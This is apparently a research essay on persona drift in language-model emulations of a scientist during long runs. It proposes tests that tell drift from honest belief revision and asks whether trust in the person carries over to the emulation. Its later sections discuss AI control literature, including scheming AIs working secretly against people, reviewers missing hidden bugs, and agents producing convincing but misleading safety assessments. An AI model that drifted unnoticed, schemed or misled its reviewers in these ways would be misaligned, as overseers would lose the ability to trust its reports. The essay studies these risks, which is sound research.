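For a review panel, one could save a copy of each reviewer after the first round and vary what it sees before it scores the paper again:

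| What the reviewer sees | What convergence would suggest |
|---|---|
| Only its own first review | Scores settle without any discussion |
| The other reviewers' scores, without reasons | Reviewers follow the numbers |
| The other reviewers' reasons, without scores or names | The arguments have an effect |
| Equally long reviews of a different paper | Shared style or added length has an effect |

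The researchers could also add a known error to some papers and let only one reviewer notice it at first. If the reviewers deliberate well, that reviewer would persuade the others, and should do so more often than a lone reviewer who is wrong and gives a bad reason.

These controls concern agreement on one answer. Asking the agents about cases they never discussed would show whether they have kept their own ways of judging. Suppose fresh emulations of Okerlund and her colleague give different answers to 40 of 100 such questions, while two fresh emulations of Okerlund differ on 8 through random variation. After a long joint project, copies of the two agents answer the same questions. If they still differ on 37, they have kept nearly all of what distinguished them, however often they agreed during the project. If they differ on only 10, they are almost as alike as two fresh emulations of Okerlund.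 Comparing each agent with its own fresh version would show which had moved, and comparing both with the no-persona model would show whether they had moved toward each other or had both reverted to that model's answers.

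## Telling drift from a change of mind

A discussion or an experiment can give an agent good reasons to change its answer. Suppose an emulation of Okerlund sees strong evidence for a hypothesis she had given a 20% chance, and its estimate stays at 20%. It is no longer thinking as she would, because she would have raised her estimate. A researcher who never changed her mind during a long project would be a poor one, so an emulation shouldn't be judged over a long run by whether its views stay the same.

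### A credence that should move

Okerlund gives 20% credence to the hypothesis that tricks which help small models will usually help large ones. Suppose the emulation tries several such tricks on a large model and most of them work. If this outcome is six times as likely when the hypothesis is true as when it is false, the evidence has a *likelihood ratio* of 6. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, multiplies the odds by that ratio:

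$$\frac{0.2}{0.8}\times 6 = 1.5, \qquad \frac{1.5}{1+1.5} = 0.6$$

The credence should therefore rise to 60%. An emulation that stays at 20% has ignored the evidence.

An emulation that goes to 86% has a different problem. Someone who started at 50% would end up there, so if the no-persona model's credence is 50%, the emulation may have reverted to it before the evidence arrived and then updated correctly from the wrong starting point. An emulation could also overshoot by counting the evidence twice, for example if the same result appears in a tool output and again in its notes. Treating these as two independent results would multiply the odds by 36 and raise the credence to 90%.

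The ratio of 6 is a judgment. Before the shuffled-label control, Okerlund might give the same outcome a ratio of only 1.5, which would raise her credence to 27%. A faithful emulation has to match how strongly she weighs a result as evidence, as well as her starting credence. An interviewer could ask her in advance how much various invented results would change her mind.

### Four standards for a legitimate change

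The natural standard for an emulation is that a change is legitimate if the original person would have made it given the same evidence and reasons. This standard preserves the person's faults, so if Okerlund is slow to give up a favorite idea, a faithful emulation of her will be slow too.

An emulation can change its mind for good reasons and still become less faithful to Okerlund, because good reasoners can respond differently to the same argument. Suppose the emulation reads a sound statistical case that two failed replications are too few to justify dropping an idea when experiments are noisy, and it raises its limit to four. Okerlund knows the argument but keeps her limit at two, because she would rather lose a good idea than spend a year on a bad one. The emulation's change isn't persona drift, because it is a response to reasons, but it makes the emulation less faithful. A standard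 that accepts any change supported by good reasons would miss this, although it would avoid the need to work out what Okerlund would have done. A complete assessment therefore has to establish both whether a change responded to reasons and whether she would have responded in the same way.

Another possible standard is whether the emulation, as it was at the start of the run, would endorse the new view. Researchers could test this by showing a fresh copy the view and the reasons for it. The test takes little compute, but a model may accept a well-written case too readily, and if the copy was unfaithful from the start, its answer is poor evidence of what Okerlund would accept.

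One could also allow beliefs to change as long as the methods behind them stay the same. This would catch an emulation that reached 60% without running the control. But methods should sometimes change too. If the emulation finds a kind of data leak that shuffled labels can't reveal, Okerlund would presumably add a second control. An emulation can also keep a rule word for word while applying it more loosely, for instance by finding an excuse to exclude each failed replication.

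The best standard for fidelity is how the original person would respond, but nobody can observe that directly during a run. The other three standards are useful mainly as evidence of it, since a careful scientist usually responds to reasons, keeps most of her methods and makes changes she would have accepted beforehand.

### The reflection principle

Philosophers have debated how a person should treat the opinions she expects to hold later. The best-known proposal is the *reflection principle*, which Bas van Fraassen introduced in 1984. Van Fraassen (1995), in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, writes it as

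$$P\big(A \mid p_t(A) = x\big) = x$$

Here $P$ is the person's present credence and $p_t$ is her credence at a later time $t$. If she supposes that her credence in $A$ at $t$ will be $x$, her present credence in $A$ under that supposition should also be $x$. Briggs's *Distorted Reflection* describes this as treating one's future self as an expert.

It follows that a person's credence today should equal the average of the credences she might have later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Suppose Okerlund expects the large experiment to succeed with a probability of 60% if her hypothesis is true and 10% if it is false. Her overall probability of success is then 20%. A success would raise her credence to 60%, and a failure would lower it to 10%, so the average is

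$$0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.2$$

She knows that she will change her mind, but the change she expects on average is zero.

Van Fraassen's example of a violation is a weather forecaster who announces in the evening that the chance of rain is 50%, although his own procedures will put the morning forecast below 20% whatever the overnight readings are. Something must be wrong with the procedures, since he could have lowered the forecast already.

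Researchers could use this to check for drift by giving many copies of the Okerlund emulation simulated results in the proportions she expects, with one success for every four failures. The copies' average credence should stay at 20%. If it rises to 35%, the copies are either misjudging the evidence or changing their credence for some other reason. The check detects a consistent shift in one direction, but it would miss copies that drift upward and downward equally.

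The principle has serious counterexamples. David Christensen imagined someone who expects to take a drug that will convince her she can fly. Under the principle, supposing she will soon be 99% sure she can fly, she should be 99% sure now. But she should obviously ignore her future opinion. *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* reports that most philosophers find the principle implausible because of cases like this, including ones where a person knows that misleading evidence will shape her future credence.

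An emulation that is likely to revert presents the same problem. If its developers expect its estimate to be 50% by step 4,000 whatever the experiments show, that expectation gives nobody a reason to adopt 50% now.

Van Fraassen defends the principle with a story about a scientist who rejects materialism, the view that everything is physical. The scientist's team discovers that a dietary deficiency causes people to believe in materialism, and he will have that deficiency for the next five years. Van Fraassen thinks the scientist should say that he will take care to change his mind "only for good reasons". If the deficiency is too strong for that, whatever he says in five years won't be his considered opinion, so the principle doesn't apply.

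This defense helps less with an emulation. A promise to change only for good reasons is an instruction, and models can repeat instructions they have stopped following. An emulation that has lost its persona still produces fluent, sensible text, so a reader can't tell from its manner that its opinions are no longer Okerlund's. Van Fraassen also discusses Richard Jeffrey's proposal to restrict the principle to changes the person considers reasonable. That removes the counterexamples, but to apply it, someone must already be able to tell reasonable changes from unreasonable ones.

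Expecting to drift is different from having drifted. *Diachronic Dutch Books* explains Briggs's distinction between a person who merely doubts herself, because she suspects she will reason badly later, and one who is incoherent, because she actually fails to update on her evidence. An emulation that warns its users about drift may still be updating exactly as Okerlund would.

Another counterexample, by Frank Arntzenius, shows that a person can have good reason to change her mind without new evidence about the question itself. A fair coin decides whether a traveler reaches Shangri-La through the mountains (heads) or by sea (tails). If he comes by sea, its guardians will replace his memories of the trip with memories of the mountains when he arrives. A traveler who walks through the mountains is certain on the way that the coin landed heads. Once he arrives, he should be only 50% sure, even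 though nobody has altered his memories, because he would remember the mountains either way.

Compaction can put an emulation in a similar position. Suppose its summary says that the control passed, and it knows that summaries sometimes record a pass when only two of three runs were good. It should then trust the result less than it did before compaction, even if this summary is accurate. To an observer, the change would look like unexplained drift.

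### Changes the earlier self can't assess

The starting self may also be unable to judge a change. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls some experiences *transformative*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, they teach a person something she could not have learned otherwise and change core features of her, such as her preferences and goals. Tasting durian, an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, teaches a person what the fruit tastes like, which other people's descriptions can't convey, but it doesn't change who she is. Becoming a parent may do both, so someone without children is poorly placed to judge the values she would have as a parent.

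Carel and Kidd (2019) argue in *Expanding transformative experience* that many such changes are gradual and cumulative. A long research project could change someone this way. After months of failed experiments on large models, Okerlund might come to prefer cheap, quick experiments, a preference she would earlier have called lazy. If her emulation made the same change, a fresh copy might reject it, but that would not show that the change was drift.

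The starting copy can't reliably judge a change in preferences if it can't appreciate the reasons for the change from a description. This is true whether or not the model learns what anything is like. The changed emulation isn't a reliable judge either, since it will probably approve of its new preferences even if it has drifted.

### Four tests on copies of a run

Some changes are easier to test. Suppose the emulation gave a hypothesis a 20% chance at the start of the run and gives it 60% at step 400, after two experiments. A small one failed, which halved the odds, and then a large one succeeded, which multiplied them by 12. Together the results have a likelihood ratio of 6, which is enough to move 20% to 60%. Researchers can save the context at step 400, edit copies of it in different ways, and ask the emulation for its credence several times with each copy.

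In one copy they would remove the evidence and every later mention of it. If the answer falls back to about 20%, the evidence probably caused the change. If it stays at 60%, something else is keeping it there, which could be drift, a stray remark such as "now that the large run has worked", or the emulation's own earlier statement that it gives 60%. Removal can also make drift look like an honest update. If the two experiments took up 40,000 tokens, deleting them makes the context much shorter, and a persona that had faded because the context was long might recover.

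Researchers can deal with that problem by replacing the evidence with neutral text of equal length, such as the log of an experiment that has no bearing on the hypothesis. If the copy now gives 20%, length alone can't explain the change. If it gives 60% with either text, the evidence probably made no difference. Neutral text can have effects too, however. In the coding sessions studied by Ding and colleagues, meaningless filler seemed to make the models hedge less. A log full of crashes might likewise make the emulation more pessimistic about everything, so researchers should try more than one replacement.

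The third test is to give the evidence to a fresh copy that has only the persona specification. If the fresh copy also gives a credence of 60%, the change is about the size that the specified character would make. If it gives 60% and the emulation at step 400 gives 86%, something else in the run has raised the credence. This might be drift or further evidence that the fresh copy never saw, so the fresh copy's prompt must include everything relevant, including the result of the control. Both copies also run on the same model and may share its mistakes. If the model gives large experiments too much weight, the two copies will agree on a credence that differs from Okerlund's.

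Finally, researchers can change the order of the evidence. Under Bayes' rule, a credence of 20% falls to 11% after a failure and then rises to 60% after a success. If the success comes first, it rises to 75% and then falls to 60%. If the emulation's final answer depends on the order, it is probably giving too much weight to whichever result it read first or last. But the difference can also be reasonable, because the reordered log may describe a project that makes no sense. For example, a scientist who has already seen the large success might never have run the small experiment. People are also sensitive to order, so a perfect emulation of Okerlund might fail the test because she would. Passing doesn't show that the emulation weighs evidence correctly either, since one that answers 60% no matter what it reads would pass.

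The table shows hypothetical answers from four emulations. The first updates properly on the evidence. The second ignores the evidence, but its credence rises as its context gets longer. The third reverts to a credence of 50% before updating, and the fourth gives too much weight to the latest result.

| What the copy reads | Honest update | Moved by length | Reverted, then updated | Swayed by the latest result |
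|---|---|---|---|---|
| The full run | 60% | 60% | 86% | 60% |
| The run without the evidence | 20% | 20% | 50% | 20% |
| Neutral text in place of the evidence | 20% | 60% | 50% | 20% |
| The evidence in a fresh copy | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| The evidence in the opposite order | 60% | 60% | 86% | 35% |

Only the neutral text distinguishes the second emulation from the honest one, and only the change of order reveals the problem with the fourth. The third emulation's problem shows in several rows, but without the fresh copy, the only way to know that 86% was too high would be to work out the right answer by hand.

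### How far models' answers move

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, measured how often models change their answers after talking or reading. They assigned no persona, so the results concern the default assistant. They asked each model a question, had it complete a task that filled its context, and asked the question again. They also tested behavior by having the model choose among tools whose use implied an opinion. Another model judged which opinion each choice reflected.

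In some tasks, two models from different developers debated a topic, or one tried to persuade the other over ten rounds. The topics were 30 moral dilemmas and 30 safety queries, and each pair of models went through them three times. In other tasks, a model read up to 80,000 words by or about political and historical figures, or researched them online. It then answered 51 survey questions on issues such as gun control and single-use plastics. Each pair of figures in the table gives the percentage of stated beliefs that changed, then the percentage for behavior.

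| Model | Debate | Reading | Online research |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 / 40.0 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
| Grok 4 | – | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |

The debate figures don't show how readily these models change their minds on ordinary questions. Geng and colleagues chose safety queries that one model would answer and another would refuse, so there was always a disagreement to resolve. The columns are also based on different questions, so it's hard to say how much more effective debate was than reading.

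Online research changed stated beliefs less than reading did, perhaps because the research agent collected short excerpts and summaries instead of whole books. An emulated researcher's work is closer to online research, but its actions may change more than its stated beliefs do. After online research, GPT-5 changed 1.7% of its stated beliefs and 9.9% of its choices. In longer persuasion, stated beliefs changed early, while behavior kept changing in later rounds.

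None of these figures separates drift from an honest change of mind, because a debate or a political book can contain good arguments. Comparing persuasion techniques is more informative. GPT-5 changed 72.7% of its stated beliefs when its partner supplied relevant information, 62.9% when the partner appealed to what most people think or approve of, and 64.4% when the partner cited high-status supporters. Popularity is usually weak evidence about a moral dilemma, so a model that responds to it almost as much as to relevant information doesn't distinguish well between good and bad reasons. Claude Sonnet 4 distinguished somewhat more, changing 27.2% of its stated beliefs in response to information and 15.1% in response to high-status supporters.

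Geng and colleagues also ran an experiment close to the first of the four tests. For ten survey topics, they used embeddings to find the sentences in each text most similar to the topic, and masked between 10 and 200 of them. Masking didn't consistently reduce the changes. With conservative texts, Grok 4's rate of change was 86.7% with 10 sentences masked and 90.0% with 200. They conclude that a text's broader framing drives the changes more than specific information about the topic does.

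That conclusion seems too strong. An 80,000-word text with 20-word sentences has 4,000 of them, so masking 200 leaves 95% of the text in place. A sentence can also be similar to a topic without being evidence about it, as Geng and colleagues acknowledge. When Grok 4 read only the ten most relevant sentences from the conservative texts, its rate of change was still 76.7%, so those sentences may have had a large effect. Each percentage appears to be based on about 30 answers, so one answer changes it by more than three percentage points.

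The models' stated beliefs consistently moved toward the politics of the text they had read, so the changes weren't just random variation. But a fair reader might also move toward the views of a persuasive book's author. Replacing each text with an equally long one on an unrelated subject would show how much of the change depended on the original text's content, but not whether its arguments deserved that much weight.

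### Scoring the size of a revision

*BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) explicitly tries to separate revision from drift, though it tests whether a model keeps track of a *user's* beliefs, not its own. The benchmark contains 2,400 simulated histories of 10 to 50 conversations each. Between conversations, the user's belief may stay the same, change because of new evidence or contradict an earlier statement. Other conversations contain no new evidence and test whether the model nudges the user toward a different view. Human annotators record what the user believes after each conversation and log any new facts.

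Among seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, those that adapted most to the user resisted drift poorly, while those that stuck closely to facts missed legitimate changes of mind. These models are old, and an emulation has a different task, but its developers could face the same trade-off, because training it to hold on to Okerlund's views might also make it slow to revise them.

One of the benchmark's scores would be useful for emulations. For a single belief, and leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, it is

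$$1 - \frac{|\hat b_t - b_t|}{|b_{t-1} - b_t|}$$

In the benchmark, $b_{t-1}$ and $b_t$ are the user's beliefs before and after the evidence, and $\hat b_t$ is the model's estimate of the new belief. For Okerlund, $b_{t-1}$ would be 20%, $b_t$ 60% and $\hat b_t$ the emulation's answer. An answer of 60% scores 1, 50% scores 0.75, 86% scores 0.35 and an unchanged 20% scores 0. The SPASM score would penalize the correct answer of 60%.

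The score works badly when the evidence should change nothing, because the denominator is then close to zero. Researchers would need to measure drift separately in those cases, for example as the difference from 20%.

### Three hard cases

An emulation can reach the right belief for the wrong reason. In the table, the emulation whose credence rises with the length of its context has a credence of 60%, the same as Okerlund would, so it gets a perfect fidelity score. The mistake becomes visible when new evidence arrives. If the next experiment's result has a likelihood ratio of 1/6, Okerlund will return to 20%, while the emulation will stay at 60% or go higher. A developer who can't wait for that experiment could test a copy of the emulation with invented results.

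A change in research taste is harder to assess because there is no correct taste to compare it with. Suppose the emulation began by choosing large, decisive experiments and by step 2,000 prefers small, quick ones. It may have learned that large runs on this computer cluster usually crash, or it may have reverted to a default habit of producing frequent results. It would help to remove the crashes from the records given to a copy of the emulation, or to ask the emulation what it would choose on a cluster that never crashes. A preference based on the crashes should disappear in both tests. The emulation may also have written the new taste into its own profile, but that edit doesn't justify the change.

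Sometimes the original person could have decided either way. Suppose a second replication fails, but it used a slightly different dataset, and Okerlund would count the failure about half the time. Neither decision by an emulation would then be drift. A faithful emulation would match her probabilities, which researchers can test only by running many copies. If 20 copies all count the failure, they are almost certainly more likely to count it than she is, because 20 independent decisions with even odds would all come out that way about once in a million.

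Park and colleagues repeated their survey after two weeks and found that real people's answers vary too. If every departure from one recorded answer counted as drift, the real person would also count as having drifted.

### Whether there is a fact about the original

A deeper objection is that nothing determines what Okerlund would have thought. She never worked through these 4,000 steps, and her conclusion might have depended on a conversation at lunch or a bad night's sleep. If there is no fact about what she would have concluded, the proposed standard can't separate legitimate changes from illegitimate ones.

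The objection holds for only some decisions. Her colleagues can say with confidence that she would have run the control, and their record of predicting her could justify that confidence. But they might have no idea which of two similar datasets she would have tried first. For decisions in between, her past behavior may support a probability for each option, and an emulation can match those probabilities even if there is no single answer.

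At step 400, Okerlund could also read the raw results and state her own credence, without seeing the emulation's conclusion or its summary of the results. The summary could carry over the judgments she is supposed to check. If she says 55% to 65%, the emulation's 60% is well supported. Her answer would show what she thinks now, which is more solid than a guess about what she would have thought after weeks of work. But the two aren't identical, because in an afternoon with a file of results she may notice less or be less attached to the project.

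If a change of taste could only come from doing the work, showing the simulated person a file of results would not put her in the emulation's position. If her past behavior doesn't show whether she would have changed in the same way either, reviewers can still judge whether the emulation had good reasons for the change. They should then record the new view as the emulation's own and not attribute it to her.

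## Whether trust in a person carries over to an emulation that changes with time

If some of an emulation's late views are its own and not Okerlund's, people who accepted its work because they trusted her need another reason to accept those views. *Inherited trust* is the argument that people may trust an emulation because they trust the person it emulates. It has three premises and a conclusion:

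1. People can trust Okerlund with this work.
2. The emulation matches her in the respects that matter for the work.
3. It goes on matching her for the whole run.
4. So people can trust the emulation with the work.

Drift threatens the third premise, but the first is also limited, because Okerlund earned her colleagues' trust in ordinary conditions, with other people around and a night's sleep between working days. A comment on *Just Imitate Humans?* raises the concern that humans, and therefore imitations of them, may not be safe in extreme or unusual circumstances. Thousands of steps of uninterrupted work with nobody to talk to would be unusual for her, so her record might be a poor guide to how even a perfect copy would behave.

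### Who has argued this way

The four-step version of the argument is a reconstruction. Several writers have defended or examined parts of it, mostly in work on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), but none of those discussed here makes the whole argument about a language model on a long run.

In Arbital's *Against mimicry*, alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes a simple form of the second premise. A "copycat" AI predicts what its user would do and does that. Its main attraction is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do", which would rule out most catastrophes. But Christiano concludes that real systems can't guarantee this, because they can't copy a person exactly.

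His example is a person who stacks some blocks in 3 seconds 95% of the time and lets the pile collapse the other 5%. A robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can fail just as the person does. By several natural measures of similarity, the robot's best imitation is to fail every time, because the person fails 5% of the time but never stacks the blocks slowly. Likewise, a model that can't find errors as Okerlund does, but can give up as she does, might get its highest fidelity score by giving up.

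Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) describes the AI company's goal of building systems "as safe as humans, for the same reasons". The company planned to emulate human-like reasoning in general, not a particular person, and expected to leave out most emotions, values and desires. It wanted people to understand the system well enough to ensure that its behavior didn't suddenly change. Conjecture contrasts this with uploading a human brain to a computer. People would trust an upload because they trusted the copying process, even if they couldn't understand the result. Copying alone might not be enough, however. Shulman's *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?* (2012) considers the possibility that early brain emulations would be untrustworthy.

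That requirement would take the place of the third premise, but a language model told to act as Okerlund doesn't meet it. Nobody understands the model's workings that well, and writing a persona specification is a much weaker basis for trust than copying a brain would be.

Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* addresses the second premise most directly. He imagines training an AI on the output of a top researcher called Bob until people would trust it to act like Bob even on work they can't evaluate directly. This would be a fast way to automate alignment research at the level of the best human experts. Carlsmith calls it a "very open question" whether such training would work, though he thinks behavioral experiments could help answer it. He asks whether the resemblance extends from tasks people can check to tasks they can't, but not whether it lasts throughout a long run.

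Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reply to six arguments that an advanced system trained to imitate humans would risk human extinction. Their conclusion is reassuring about extinction, but it doesn't establish that trust in a person carries over to an emulation of them, because the emulation could pose no such danger and still make poor research decisions.

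The closest proposal to the full argument is in the comments on *How might we safely pass the buck to AI*, where the post's author, Josh Clymer, suggests simulating Eliezer Yudkowsky, an alignment researcher who was questioning him there. A faithful simulation of three months of Yudkowsky's work would help create and check a simulation of six months, which would do the same for twelve months, and so on up to many decades. Humans would trust the first simulation, and each simulation would have grounds to trust the next.

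Clymer accepts that errors might compound, but thinks faithful simulations would watch for them. They could, for example, create varied copies that break in different ways and notice one another's faults. Eight doublings would extend three months to 64 years. If each doubling had an independent 95% chance of preserving fidelity, all eight would succeed about 66% of the time. Yudkowsky objected to the first step because he didn't think anyone could train a model to simulate him successfully without it becoming dangerous. Clymer later said he had meant the scheme as an illustration and didn't expect safety to scale efficiently that way.

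### Which author the model is predicting

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues come closest to stating the third premise in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023). They treat a language model as a predictor and suggest getting useful research from it by having it predict what humans would write. They argue that trusting a long chain of reasoning requires knowing what sort of reasoner the model is predicting at each *forward pass*, the computation that produces one token. Okerlund's name at the top of the context doesn't establish what sort of reasoner the model is predicting when it writes a token 400 steps later.

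Hubinger and colleagues give an example in which GPT-3.5's prediction of who wrote an article on the future of AI seemed to change. The model named the author as Sophia when the byline followed the title, but as "an AI writer" when the byline came after the article, which the model had just written. The model may have detected that the text read like an AI's. But they point out that a byline at the end may itself suggest an AI author, and that fine-tuning may have made the model more likely to mention AI.

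If models do infer an author from their own output, small imperfections could add up. Suppose a model starts out 99% sure that it is continuing Okerlund's work, and the text of each step is 1% more likely to have come from an AI than from her. If the steps count as independent evidence, the odds of an AI author at step 400 are

$$\frac{0.01}{0.99}\times 1.01^{400} \approx 0.54$$

which is a probability of 35%. By step 1,000 it is over 99%. Real steps aren't independent, and a model trained as an assistant may not reason like this, so the calculation shows only that a nearly perfect imitation could undermine itself over a long run.

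Very good work could have the same effect. Hubinger and colleagues note that an exceptionally strong chess game from 1990 was most likely played by humans, while one from 2022 was almost certainly played by an AI. Similarly, an emulation that finishes a month of Okerlund's work in an afternoon gives the model evidence that she isn't the author.

A formal result in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) resembles the third premise. The paper points out that one mistake by an imitator can lead to completely different events, and that earlier guarantees covered only settings that restart. It studies a learner that deliberately underestimates the probability of each action the person might take and uses the remaining probability to ask her. For example, the learner might have three theories of Okerlund, which give her a 70%, 80% and 90% chance of stopping after a failure. If it uses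 the lowest estimate for each action, it has a 70% chance of stopping, a 10% chance of continuing and a 20% chance of asking her.

The paper proves that if an event would have been unlikely with the person in charge throughout, its probability with the imitator in charge is also limited. The imitator asks the person questions when it is unsure, and these quickly become rarer. But the guarantee depends on the imitator being able to tell when it is unsure and the person being available to answer. An emulation that works alone for days cannot ask Okerlund, and it may be confident in an answer she would reject.

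### Two runs that pass the same test

Suppose an Okerlund emulation makes the decision she would have made 90% of the time at the start of a 1,000-step run and 70% of the time at the end. In one version, agreement falls evenly over the first 50 steps and then stays flat. In the other, it falls evenly over the whole run. The averages are

$$\frac{50\times 80\% + 950\times 70\%}{1000} = 70.5\% \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{90\% + 70\%}{2} = 80\%$$

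With one decision per step, the first run contains 295 decisions that Okerlund would not have made, and the second contains 200.

Both emulations would score 90% on a test before the run, and so would one that never drifted. The test is therefore evidence for the second premise but not for the third, and asking more questions at the start would only make the 90% more precise. Both emulations would score 70% on a second test at the end, which would show that they had drifted but not that one had made many more bad decisions. A test at step 50 would distinguish them, with scores of 70% and 89%.

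Both patterns are plausible. Some of the coding agents studied by Ding and colleagues had changed their manner within 25 steps, while the personas of the simulated students studied by Leins and colleagues were still fading when the conversations ended.

The averages also don't show when the important decisions occur. If the ten decisions that settle the project's conclusions all fall in the last 100 steps, average agreement on them is 70% with early drift and 71% with steady drift. If the decisions are independent, the chance that all ten match Okerlund's is about 3% in either run, compared with 35% at the original level of agreement.

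People who trust Okerlund have watched her finish long projects, so they have better evidence about her persistence than about the emulation's. Comparable evidence for an emulation would come from complete runs of similar length on similar work, with tests at many points. Those runs would need to use the same model, since a newer version may drift differently.

### Restarting before the drift sets in

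One remedy is to replace the emulation before it has changed much. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, proposed this for brain emulations, which don't yet exist. People would test a saved emulation exhaustively to learn its motives and loyalties. Fresh copies would then do the work, each replaced after a short time, before its values could diverge. With a language model, the scaffold would periodically restart the model with only the persona specification in its context.

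If each fresh copy begins at 90% and carries no history, restarting every $L$ steps gives an average agreement, in percent, of

$$70 + \frac{500}{L}\ \text{with early drift (for } L \ge 50\text{)}, \qquad 90 - \frac{L}{100}\ \text{with steady drift}$$

| Restart | Average with early drift | Average with steady drift |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 70.5% | 80% |
| Every 200 steps | 72.5% | 88% |
| Every 50 steps | 80% | 89.5% |
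| Every 10 steps | 88% | 89.9% |

Restarting every 50 steps adds 9.5 points in both cases. Restarting every 200 steps adds 8 points when drift is steady but only 2 when it is early, because each copy then spends three-quarters of its time at the lower level. Restarts do little about early drift unless the time between them is no longer than the time the drift takes.

### What restarts cost a long project

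A copy with no history can't continue a project. Suppose each attempt at a replication takes 40 steps and fails, and the scaffold restarts the emulation every 50 steps. Each copy sees one failure and is replaced before the second, so none has reason to apply Okerlund's rule and abandon the work. Every copy could closely match her on the decisions it faces while the project runs long after she would have ended it.

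The copies could pass on notes, but reading them takes time. If each of 20 copies spends 10 of its 50 steps catching up, the project loses 200 of its 1,000 steps. Notes also lose detail and can carry over the effects of drift. With early drift, a copy that writes its notes at step 45 agrees with Okerlund only 72% of the time, so its successor will have her specification but also a plan she might have rejected.

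Restarts also erase learning. An emulation that has raised its credence from 20% to 60% for good reasons goes back to 20% unless the notes include the evidence. The restart then makes it less faithful to Okerlund, who would have remembered the experiments.

Some work can't be divided into short pieces. In the discussion of *How might we safely pass the buck to AI*, a commenter on Clymer's proposal argued that several simulations working for three months can't, in general, replace one that works for six, because too little information passes between them even if they work one after another. Clymer replied that his proposal was probably far from the best approach.

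Hubinger and colleagues face a similar trade-off, since they think short runs are safer but greatly limit research in which each result depends on the last. They also warn against feeding one run's output into the next, because a year of research that appears overnight is less likely to be human work than research that took a year. Their main fear is that the model will start predicting a malicious AI, which would be much worse than losing Okerlund's habits. But by the same reasoning, a fresh copy might not treat a thick file of finished work as Okerlund's.

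One suggested alternative is to run separate parts of a problem in parallel. This works only if the problem divides cleanly, and the parts may not add up to what the person would have done. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky argues that when a large group of agents understands something its members don't, the group "doesn't inherit alignment from the little agents". Similarly, twenty parallel runs that each emulate Okerlund faithfully may not produce a project she would have approved as a whole.

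For longer jobs, Shulman suggests saving a new copy once the emulation has learned what it needs, and making later copies from that one. With steady drift, a copy saved at step 50 agrees with Okerlund 89% of the time, and a series of 50-step copies made from it would average 88.5%. With early drift, the saved copy is already at 70%, and so is every copy made from it. Developers would therefore need to test the saved copy before reusing it, even if the original specification had passed.

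### People change and tire too

Okerlund would also change over a long project. Shulman notes that human productivity varies dramatically with fatigue, distraction and boredom, and people trust their colleagues anyway. It would be unfair to demand more constancy from an emulation than from the person it emulates.

This reply sets a reasonable standard for the third premise but doesn't show that emulations meet it. An emulation at step 1,000 should be compared with Okerlund after a similar amount of work, rather than when she is rested. If she agrees with her rested self 75% of the time by then, an emulation that agrees with it 70% of the time is only slightly worse. If she still agrees 88% of the time, her fatigue doesn't excuse the emulation's lower agreement.

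Okerlund's colleagues also know that when she tires, she slows down, makes more typing errors and goes home, and that she has mostly recovered by the next day. An emulation can lose her judgment while writing as quickly and fluently as before. When Okerlund has a bad week, only one person's work is affected, but fifty copies of her emulation might all drift in the same direction.

### Falling back on the default assistant

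Another reply is that drift may be harmless because the emulation will turn into the default assistant, which its developer has trained to behave well. This could be true, and the assistant might even do some of the work better than Okerlund. But her record is a reason to trust the emulation only while it still resembles her. After that, trust has to rest on evidence about the assistant.

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* discusses what that evidence would have to show. It mainly considers a much larger handover, in which AIs do nearly all the work of developing their successors and also make strategic decisions. The essay says that such AIs must not be scheming (secretly working against people) and must be aligned, effective at the key tasks, and capable of good judgment in areas with little or no feedback. None of these requirements concerns whom the AI resembles.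 A single research project calls for less, and the essay also considers deferring to AIs on some tasks while keeping control of others.

An assistant could meet them, but then its users could have chosen the assistant from the start. By the end of the run, the persona would have added only Okerlund's name to the reports, which might lead readers to trust them more than they should.

A partial reversion is harder to assess. An emulation halfway between Okerlund and the assistant might keep her confidence but stop running the control experiments that justified it. Neither her record nor tests of the ordinary assistant would show how that mixture behaves. Drift also doesn't always lead to the assistant, as shown by the shopkeeping agent that claimed to wear a blazer.

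### Checking the work instead of its author

If people can check the emulation's results, they may not need to trust it at all. For some kinds of research, this is the best reply to the worry that trust in the person doesn't carry over. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about evaluating work that people can test with experiments or formal methods, and much less optimistic about work that they can evaluate only by thinking about it.

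Checking results can also reveal drift. In the invented figures used earlier, Okerlund leaves out her control 2% of the time and the model with no persona leaves it out 40% of the time. If the emulation has fully reverted to the model with no persona, a reviewer who examines ten of its results has a 99% chance of finding at least one without the control.

Most checks depend partly on knowing who did the work. Carlsmith describes a detective who believes a suspect's alibi because it is detailed and consistent, and an ordinary person would have trouble inventing such a story. The same alibi would be much weaker evidence if the suspect were vastly more intelligent. A code review may catch innocent mistakes but not bugs that someone hid on purpose.

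An emulation can cause a similar problem without hiding anything. A reviewer who thinks a report reflects Okerlund's judgment will look for the mistakes she makes. He may not ask why the report leaves out a dataset, because she always has a good reason when she leaves one out. But the report may look the same if the emulation left the dataset out because the file was slow to load. It's even harder to notice that an experiment is missing if only Okerlund would have thought of it.

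Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that many alignment research tasks are hard to supervise, so AI agents could produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments even if none of them were trying to deceive anyone. When reviewers can't evaluate the work directly, they have to rely more on what they know about its author, and if that author is a drifting emulation, their knowledge goes out of date during the run.

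### Differences that may not matter

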